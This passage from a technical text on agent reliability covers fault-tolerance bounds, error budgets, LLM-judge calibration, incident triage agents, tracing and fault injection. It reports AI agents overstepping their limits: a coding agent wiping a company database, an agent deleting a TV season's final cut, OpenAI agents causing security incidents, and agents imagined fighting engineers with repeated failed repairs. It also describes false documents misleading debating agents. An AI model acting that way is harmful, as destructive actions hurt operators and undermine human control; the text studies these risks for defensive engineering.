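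The bound means that some strategy can defeat any given protocol when a third or more of the participants are faulty. An experiment tests only the strategies that its designers chose. The filter that Anand and Pappas used kept working above the bound because their saboteurs proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that saboteurs who proposed more ordinary numbers could evade it.

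The generals also can't tell whether an order is good, while agents can often judge an answer on its merits. When an answer is easy to check, like the factors of 8,051, one honest agent is enough no matter how many liars disagree, so the bound does not apply.

Anand and Pappas's number game had an easier goal than the generals problem. The honest agents only had to end with the same number, so a program that always chose 25 would have succeeded with any number of saboteurs. That program would fail the generals' validity condition because it ignores the commander's order. Jo and Park also assume signed messages and a known maximum delay, conditions under which the one-third limit does not apply.

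### When honest agents are wrong together

Some designers use fault bounds to protect against ordinary model errors. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel and colleagues treat wrong answers as crash faults, so 2*f* + 1 agents can tolerate *f* errors. But a crashed component gives no answer, while a mistaken model gives one that other agents may accept. The majority of 2*f* + 1 agents is right only if at most *f* of them are wrong, which the protocol does not ensure.

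He and Yu therefore add a separate limit, *e*, on the number of honest agents that may approve the same invalid action, so approval must require more than *f* + *e* votes. If a shared cause misleads enough agents to meet the threshold, a wrong approval is at least as likely as that cause, however many copies of the model vote.

The limit *e* may have to be as large as the whole group. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight model answers agreed in the first round. Its figures imply that all eight were wrong on 8–12% of all questions in three benchmarks, and on 23% in a harder one. A classical protocol with eight participants tolerates two faulty participants. Raising the threshold to eight votes would not have blocked any of these wrong answers.

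*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the refund case. Three honest agents debated a question after some or all of them had read a false passage about it. When all three had read it, their accuracy was 16 to 45 percentage points below that of a single agent that had not read it. When only one had read it, debate was no better than a majority vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was worse. The researchers used the passages that two model judges had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary errors in documents may do less harm.

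When all three agents read the passage and then voted, warning them that it might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote did not help. A warning works best if the model already knows the right answer, but the refund agents have no other knowledge of the company's policy.

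New evidence can help in such cases. In *Unanimously Wrong*, when the model was shown retrieved evidence against its unanimous answer, it changed 14–27% of its wrong answers and only 3–6% of its correct ones. When it was told to argue the other side without new evidence, it changed none. Most of the wrong answers stayed the same even with new evidence, so new evidence is only a partial remedy.

A harness can also count independent sources instead of agents. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends recording which evidence supports each conclusion, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support. For the refund, this record would show that all four votes relied on one document. Code could then look up the current policy in the company's database before the company pays the refund.

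Byzantine protocols are still useful when agents from several companies share a record, such as a list of orders and payments, and one of them might cheat. Ordinary code should run the protocol, and the models should only supply proposals. Each company also has to check those proposals against its own data, because the protocol preserves false entries as well as true ones.

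## Service levels and error budgets for agents

An agent whose outputs pass through checks, votes and permissions will still get some tasks wrong. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running, decide in advance how many failures they will accept and use that number to control how fast the software changes.

### Indicators, objectives and budgets

Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the standard definitions. A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of some aspect of a service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows, here 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. A large service is seldom down everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead. If a service receives a million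 requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors, as Thurgood calculates in *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018).

The budget settles a dispute between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who would rather leave a working service alone. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a practice in which developers may release as long as some budget remains, and slow down or roll back when it runs low. Under Thurgood's stricter policy, a team that has exceeded its budget for the previous four weeks halts all changes except urgent fixes and security patches. The policy targets changes because they cause roughly 70% of outages.

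A team is also supposed to spend its error budget. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service with 99.99% reliability from one with 99.999%, and getting from 99.99% to 99.999% may cost far more than the previous improvement. A team with plenty of error budget left can take more risks.

### What to measure in an agent

Telukunta and colleagues extend the budget from requests to an agent's decisions. If an agent makes *N* decisions in a period, the budget is

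*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*.

A billing agent that handles 20,000 tasks a month with a 99% target may fail 200 of them, if each task counts as one decision. The team still has to define what counts as a failure. Google writes that correctness should matter in all systems, but that meeting a correctness target is usually not the reliability engineers' job. For an agent, correctness is most of what users care about. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that an agent's service contract should also state how much uncertainty is tolerable, how much of the output someone validates, and what limits the cost when an agent branches and retries.

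Five indicators cover most of this for the billing agent:

| Indicator | Possible definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of invoices with the right charge, receipt and ticket | A wrong charge with matching records looks like a success |
| Wrong actions | Actions the agent should not have taken, per 1,000 tasks | An agent that refuses every task scores zero |
| Cost | Spending on models and tools per successful task | An average can hide one runaway loop |
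| Time | Time from request to finished task, including waits for a person | Tasks that the agent abandons early make it look faster |
| Escalations | Share of tasks that the agent hands to a person | A low rate may mean that the agent guesses when it should ask |

The team has to read these measures together, because an agent can improve one by worsening another. Google's advice to track high percentiles as well as averages matters more than usual for cost and time. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and describes how a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The catalogue can't show how common such overruns are, since it includes only cases where one occurred.

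### Reliability beyond average accuracy

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80% and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. A team can send the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics that capture such differences. They group them into four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

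- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm follows.

For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². The first agent scores 1 on every task, and the second scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

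The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over these two years, far less than accuracy did. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

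Most agents coped well with injected API, authentication and tool-calling errors, but rewording an instruction still changed some models' results. These errors were not silent faults, so the results don't contradict the poor recovery from silent faults that Zhu and colleagues measured. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. On the general-assistant tasks, however, models got no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. Teams that escalate low-confidence tasks rely on this ability.

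The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and models released since mid-2026 may do better. Its overall score averages three dimensions with equal weights, which is a judgment call, so a team is better off picking the metrics that affect its own tasks. For the billing agent, incorrect amounts deserve attention first because they were the most common violation in the customer-service tests.

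### Can the team count its failures?

A team needs to count failures to use an error budget. An agent's wrong answers usually don't appear in a log the way a web server's errors do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents. People can grade only a small share of the work, so many teams will want a model judge to grade the rest.

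A judge's raw count is biased, but the team can correct it. Suppose a judge flags 6% of tasks as failures. Its sensitivity, the share of failed tasks that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of correct tasks that it passes, is 97%. If the true failure rate is *f*, the judge flags 0.80 × *f* of all tasks correctly and 0.03 × (1 − *f*) by mistake. Setting the sum equal to 0.06 and solving for *f* gives

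*f* = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 = 3.9%.

With a 95% target, the raw figure would halt releases, while the corrected figure puts the agent within its error budget. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The paper estimates accuracy instead of the failure rate, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Anyone applying the formula to failures has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

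The correction depends heavily on specificity when failures are rare. If the judge passed 95% of correct tasks instead of 97%, the same 6% would mean a true failure rate of only 1.3%. Measuring specificity to within a point or two takes many labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.4 on whether pairs of points from peer reviews were similar, and the model got 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs right. Its measured specificity was therefore 96.8%, but with only 94 pairs, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 91% to 99%. For the billing agent, this range would put the true failure rate anywhere from zero to about 6%.

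A judge doesn't always save human effort either. Suppose people grade 1,000 random tasks and find 39 failures. Their grades alone put the failure rate at 3.9%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. If the team instead uses these grades to calibrate the judge and has it grade 10,000 other tasks, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 1.7 points. The judge saves effort only when the team reuses the calibration in later months. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, reusing it for another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way on both models, and a model update can break that assumption.

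Human labels can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect reference answers. An agent that solved one of those tasks could have received a failing grade.

### How soon does a change show?

An error budget can guide releases only if a rise in failures becomes visible within the budget period. Suppose a team wants to know whether its agent's failure rate has risen from 2% to 3%. With the usual standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of graded tasks it needs in each period is

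(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

A busy web service handles that many requests in a few seconds. If people grade 50 of the agent's tasks a day, each period takes 76 days. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity is faster but makes the change harder to detect, because it would flag 4.5% of tasks before the change and 5.3% after it. The team then needs about 12,400 judged tasks per period, or 19 days of the billing agent's work. Large changes can be detected much sooner. With correct grades, detecting a jump from 2% to 10% takes only about 135 tasks per period.

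Operators of web services often set alerts on the burn rate, which is the speed at which a service uses up its error budget divided by the speed that would make the budget last exactly to the end of the period. Kilo's *Agent Observability*, a plan for monitoring a coding agent, proposes calling an engineer when the burn rate over five minutes reaches 14.4. At that speed, a 30-day budget lasts 50 hours. The billing agent handles only about two tasks in five minutes, so with a 99% target a single failure would push its burn rate above 40. The alert would go off at every failure it could detect and still miss silent ones. A window of several days would suit an agent with this little traffic better, together with a breaker on output quality for sudden drops.

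### Two hundred clumsy replies and one deleted database

The billing agent's budget of 200 failures counts every failure equally. If the agent sends 200 clumsily worded receipts, it uses up the whole budget and the team halts its releases, but deleting the customer database uses up only half a percent. Telukunta and colleagues propose a formula with the same flaw, since it adds cost overruns, policy breaches and invented actions together.

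Google's engineers recognised long before agents that some failures are more serious than others. In *Embracing Risk*, they compare two failures in a contacts application. In the first, it sometimes doesn't show profile pictures, and in the second, it shows a user's private contacts to someone else. They would fix the first while the service runs, but consider it appropriate to take the service down completely for the second.

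Weighting failures by severity helps only up to a point. Rabanser and colleagues weight low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. A team could count the deleted database as 10,000 failures, but then a single deletion would exhaust any budget, and the team would see the loss in its budget only after it happened. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

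A better answer is to keep separate budgets for failures of different severity and to have no budget for irreversible ones. For 20,000 tasks a month, the billing agent's rules might be:

| Severity | Example | Monthly allowance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A clumsy receipt | 400 | Improve the prompt in ordinary work |
| Correctable | A wrong charge that the company refunds | 20 | Halt other changes and have people review more charges |
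| Serious | One customer's invoice sent to another | 0 | Stop that kind of task and investigate |
| Irreversible | A deleted database with no backup | No budget | Withhold the permission |

The last row needs permissions because measurement can't establish that the risk is low enough. If the agent completes 20,000 tasks in a month without deleting anything, its true rate could still be three deletions a month, since an agent with that rate would have a clean month about 5% of the time. An error budget also works too slowly, because halting releases after a deletion doesn't recover what was lost. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the entire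 final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality show in October.

LegalZoom, a legal services company, doesn't show its model any tools that change records. The model can only propose a change, which separate software applies after a person approves it. Approval slows the work somewhat, so AWS recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval.

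### Who controls change?

Halting releases works when the team's own changes cause most of the failures, but agents are more exposed to changes made elsewhere. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 70% of practitioners relied on prompting off-the-shelf models rather than training their own. If the provider updates the model, the agent changes even while the team's releases are frozen. Thurgood's policy exempts an outage caused by another team's service only if that team has frozen its own releases, and a model provider won't do that for one customer.

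With version pinning, the harness requests one dated version of the model instead of whichever is newest. The team can then choose when to switch, but only until the provider retires the pinned version. Waiting can also make the switch harder. Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep working during a freeze, their changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. Similarly, a team that skips three model versions has to deal with all their differences at once.

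Before switching, the team can run both versions on the same regression tests, a fixed set of past tasks with known answers, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Each task needs several runs, since one success may be luck. Running the tests weekly on the current version can also reveal changes in tools or data. But a fixed set goes out of date, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend varying the tasks, for example by renaming fields or reordering a tool's replies.

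A canary release then sends a small share of real tasks to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Its weakness is again the small number of tasks. With 5% of the billing agent's work, the new version would get 33 tasks a day. Even with correct grades, confirming a rise in failures from 2% to 3% would take about 70 days, compared with three or four days for a rise to 10%. A canary therefore protects only against updates that are much worse. It also requires a pinned version, because otherwise the provider can switch all the traffic at once.

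Telukunta and colleagues propose using the error budget to adjust the agent's autonomy instead of the release schedule. The agent may do more alone while the budget is healthy, and more of its work goes to human review as the budget runs out. This works even when the provider caused the failures, because the team always controls how much the agent may do alone. But reviewers catch mistakes before they reach a customer, so the budget recovers even if the agent hasn't improved, and the agent regains its autonomy. To avoid this cycle, the team should count errors in what the agent proposed, before anyone corrected it.

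### An agent that triages incidents

Amazon's Kiro team runs the service that connects users of Kiro, a coding tool, to AI models. The team has gradually given an agent a larger role in its operations. When an alarm goes off, someone has to find out whether the problem is real, what broke and whom it affects. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026), by Somarouthu, a developer on the team, describes how an agent took over this work.

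In the main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's replies were stalling halfway. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step. It had ruled out the competing explanations and linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call read this and decided what to do.

The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and its credentials for Amazon's cloud accounts are read-only, so the team can let it investigate freely and put controls on the remaining calls. When a judgement is unclear, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. Engineers' corrections go into a store that later sessions read. The software that fills this store once caused trouble by accepting whatever text was pending as a lesson.

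The team sells the tool it describes, and a fast diagnosis isn't necessarily correct. The 96.9% share of read-only calls also doesn't measure risk, because one wrong write can do more damage than thousands of reads. Still, the order in which the team extended its trust makes sense. A wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time, but the engineer can check it against the linked queries before anything changes.

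Microsoft's *run modes* documentation describes a similarly cautious approach for its own operations agent. Responses to incidents wait for a person's approval by default, and an administrator has to raise a global limit before any of them can run without approval. AWS describes a system that automatically gives agents more autonomy after sustained good scores.

### Will the automation cause stranger incidents?

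Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, goes much further and argues that agents should be the first to respond to every alarm, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that some teams will do this and that it will work in many cases, but sees a danger when an incident is too complex for the agents.

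Tane assumes that the agents will then ask for help. Hochstein worries that they will keep trying to fix the problem and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since. They might also have to fight agents that keep attempting failed repairs. Hochstein compares such agents to automatic control systems, such as those whose unexpected behaviour contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Better models may not help, because more capable agents may also be harder to predict. As evidence, Hochstein points to OpenAI agents that pursued their goals in ways no colleague would have, which led to security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

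Hochstein predicts such incidents but doesn't estimate how often they will happen. Tired engineers also make outages worse, so a fair comparison would count the incidents that agents resolve quickly as well as those they aggravate. But a good track record doesn't refute the argument, because it consists mostly of ordinary incidents. An agent that has fixed 300 of them without a mishap could still make one in a hundred worse, and a rare, complex incident may be unlike any of the 300.

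The Kiro team's design avoids most of this danger because an agent with read-only access can mislead people but can't make a fault worse with failed repairs. A team that wants automatic repairs can allow them one kind at a time, starting with those that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a server. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which ordinary software allows an action only if latency, the error budget, the number of users at risk and the health of related services all meet set conditions. Those measurements may be wrong in a complex incident, so the harness should also stop after one failed repair and call a person. That person needs a switch to remove the agents' write access before starting work.

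## Traces, incident reviews and fault injection

An engineer who takes over from a failing agent has to find out what the agent did and why. Error rates aren't enough to determine either, so the harness has to record more detail from the start.

### Metrics, logs and traces

A metric is a number that engineers track over time, such as failed charges per hour. A log lists individual events with their times. A trace records the path of one request through all the programs that handle it. It consists of spans, each recording one operation, its start and end times, and the operation that called it. If a web page takes six seconds to load, the trace shows which service took most of that time.

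For conventional software, timings and errors often reveal where the fault is, and engineers can then read the code. An agent's trace also needs:

- the context that the model received
- the versions of the model and the prompt
- the arguments and result of each tool call
- the state change that followed, such as the new entry in the payment service's records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for trace data so that different companies' tools can read it. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for each time a program invokes an agent. The span's fields include the agent's version, the conversation, the number of tokens, the model requested and the model that responded. A separate document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines a span for each tool call.

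By default, these spans leave out most of what an engineer needs to investigate a wrong amount. Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are optional because they can be large and may contain private data. For production systems with these concerns, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. In the April 2026 version, the tool span has a field for the tool's result but none for the state change, so a team has to add its own.

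The standard is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Newer additions cover planning steps and scores from evaluators. Field names may still change, so a team should record which version it uses.

### Tracing the $300 charge

Suppose the billing agent has charged $300 for a $30 invoice:

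| Record | What it contains | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | One more successful task at normal cost | Nothing unusual |
| Default trace | One call to the charge tool, with no error | Which model and tool took part |
| Tool arguments | An amount of $300 | The error, if someone compares the amount with the invoice |
| Payment service's record | A completed charge of $300 | That the customer really paid it |
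| Model's context | The invoice, the ticket and notes from memory | Whether the wrong amount was already in the input |

If a ticket in the context contains $300, the ticket is the most likely cause of the error. An engineer can test this by sending the saved context to the same model 100 times without executing any tool calls. If 95 outputs contain $300, and only one in 100 does after the engineer corrects the ticket, the ticket caused the error. If only one of the original 100 outputs contains $300, the charge was probably an unlucky sample.

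The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence, because it is new text sampled after the event. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made this worse by repeatedly deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Claude continued working "without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", so any reason it gave for an earlier action would have been a reconstruction. Saved reasoning is more useful, but it may also omit something that influenced the output.

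A second model can help search the records. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but finds that they still struggle to distinguish causes from correlations. An engineer should therefore test a model's proposed cause the same way as the ticket.

### Worse answers from a running service

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers while the service stayed up. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three overlapping bugs:

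- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally produced text that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
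- Another change in late August exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the likeliest next token from consideration. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running.

The compiler bug is a good example of a Heisenbug and also shows a danger of masking faults. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem and unintentionally hid the deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

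Users noticed the decline, just as a person noticed most of the failures in Wu's system. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The reports also seemed to contradict each other, because each bug had different symptoms and a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

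Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that could have helped them reproduce the bugs.

Averages can hide such a fault. Suppose tasks fail 10% of the time on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises to only 10.08%. By the same standards as in the earlier billing agent calculation, detecting this rise takes about 2.2 million graded tasks per period. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, it takes about 5,900. But if each trace records which group of servers handled the request, comparing the two groups takes only about 200 tasks from each.

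Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation affected by the compiler bug with an exact one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of proper unit tests and thought the plan relied too heavily on evaluations.

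### A second decline, caused by the harness

A decline in spring 2026 tells engineers more about agents, because its causes were in the software around the model. Anthropic traced it to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
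| 26 March: delete old reasoning once when a user returns after an hour | Faster, cheaper sessions | A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April: word limits in the prompt | Shorter output | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation | 20 April |

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, so adding more unit tests is not a complete solution either. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

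The bug probably left a sign in the metrics, because each deletion also prevented the system from reusing cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. OpenTelemetry's agent span has a field for the number of tokens read from a cache. A chart of that number for resumed sessions might have revealed the bug before any evaluation could.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also tests the effect of removing individual lines, releases risky changes gradually, and has more of its staff use the public version.

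### Why "the model made a mistake" is not a root cause

Reliability engineers try to review incidents without blaming individuals. They assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that let an ordinary mistake do harm. Avoiding blame also helps reviewers learn what happened, since people who expect punishment may withhold facts.

Blaming the model for an incident ends the investigation too early, just as blaming a person does, even though a model doesn't need protection from punishment. "The model made a mistake" fits almost any agent incident, so it doesn't explain why this one happened, and it suggests no fix except a better model. In spring 2026, blaming the model would have led engineers away from the harness, where the faults were.

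Those reviewing the $300 charge should ask why the ticket had the wrong amount, why the model could supply an amount that code could have looked up, why the model's permissions allowed the charge, and why nobody noticed sooner. Each answer gives the team something to fix.

The model may still be part of the cause. If the team replays the saved context on several models and only one writes $300, changing the model is a reasonable repair. After incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic assessed the model's conduct, but also found that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet after Claude had been told it had no access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for isolated test environments with no internet access by default.

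### Causing faults on purpose

Incident reviews cover only failures that have already happened. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that many faults are too rare or dependent on timing for engineers to wait for them. With fault injection, engineers cause the faults themselves and watch how the system responds. Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered, does this in production systems under controlled conditions.

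The tests should target particular safeguards. For the billing agent, a team could use a test account and inject these faults:

| Injected fault | Safeguard | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The reply disappears after a successful charge | Idempotency key | The payment service records one charge |
| The harness crashes before sending the receipt | Log and reconciliation | A new harness sends the receipt without charging again |
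| A ticket says $300 while the invoice says $30 | Comparison with the invoice | The harness blocks the charge |

Unlike the crash and the lost reply, the false ticket triggers no error handling. The tester has to know the right amount and choose a believable wrong one, because a ticket for $30,000 might only show that the range check works.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Like MCP-Injector, it changes what the tools return, injecting timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies and changed data formats. Code checks the final state. The evaluation covered 1,280 runs of two agent designs, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

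Rewording the tasks and adding distractions lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. In a separate test with one type of fault at a time, the success rate was 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each percentage in this test is based on 80 runs. The best and worst results differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance.

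One agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and the other, which also reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. These counts include only explicit errors, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents handle plausible falsehoods. Gupta also writes that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest drops in the results are about 13 percentage points. The tasks were simple and both models are old, so the method is more useful now than the scores.

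### Lost messages and incomplete ones

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into messages between agents. Their main experiment used 100 tasks, three models and three ways of organising the agents, with three repetitions. In the simplest arrangement, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure.

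Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Injected fault | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| A readable message lacks required details | 76.2% |
| A message has altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives or misses its deadline | 0% |

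The failure rates include some tasks with correct answers, because a task could also fail for lack of supporting evidence. In one example, the verifier accepted a message with three required fields missing, and the run counted as a silent failure even though the final answer was correct.

Giving the evidence a second, direct route to the deciding agent raised success under faults from 3.3% to 53.0%. The extra route helped far more with lost messages than with misleading ones. In a matched comparison, silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs without the route and 16.6% with it. Because other failures fell much more, silent failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6% of all failures. Switching models recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while adding the route recovered 19–27%.

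Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending messages and suppressing duplicates recovered 67.9% of them, and checking the evidence and fetching it again recovered the other 32.1%, with no overlap. When the same fault affected every route to the evidence, using both protections recovered none of the 18 runs in either arrangement tested.

### What a passed test leaves open

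A passed test covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. An agent that recovers from a thousand crashes may still accept false information in a ticket, and one that rejects a made-up price may still accept an outdated refund policy. Passing every trial doesn't rule out a low failure rate or show how often such faults occur in production. The team also has to repeat the tests after each update.

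A task can succeed even when a safeguard fails. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, agents with the extra route completed every task despite the injected faults, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Testers therefore also need to check the trace to see whether the safeguard rejected the false evidence.
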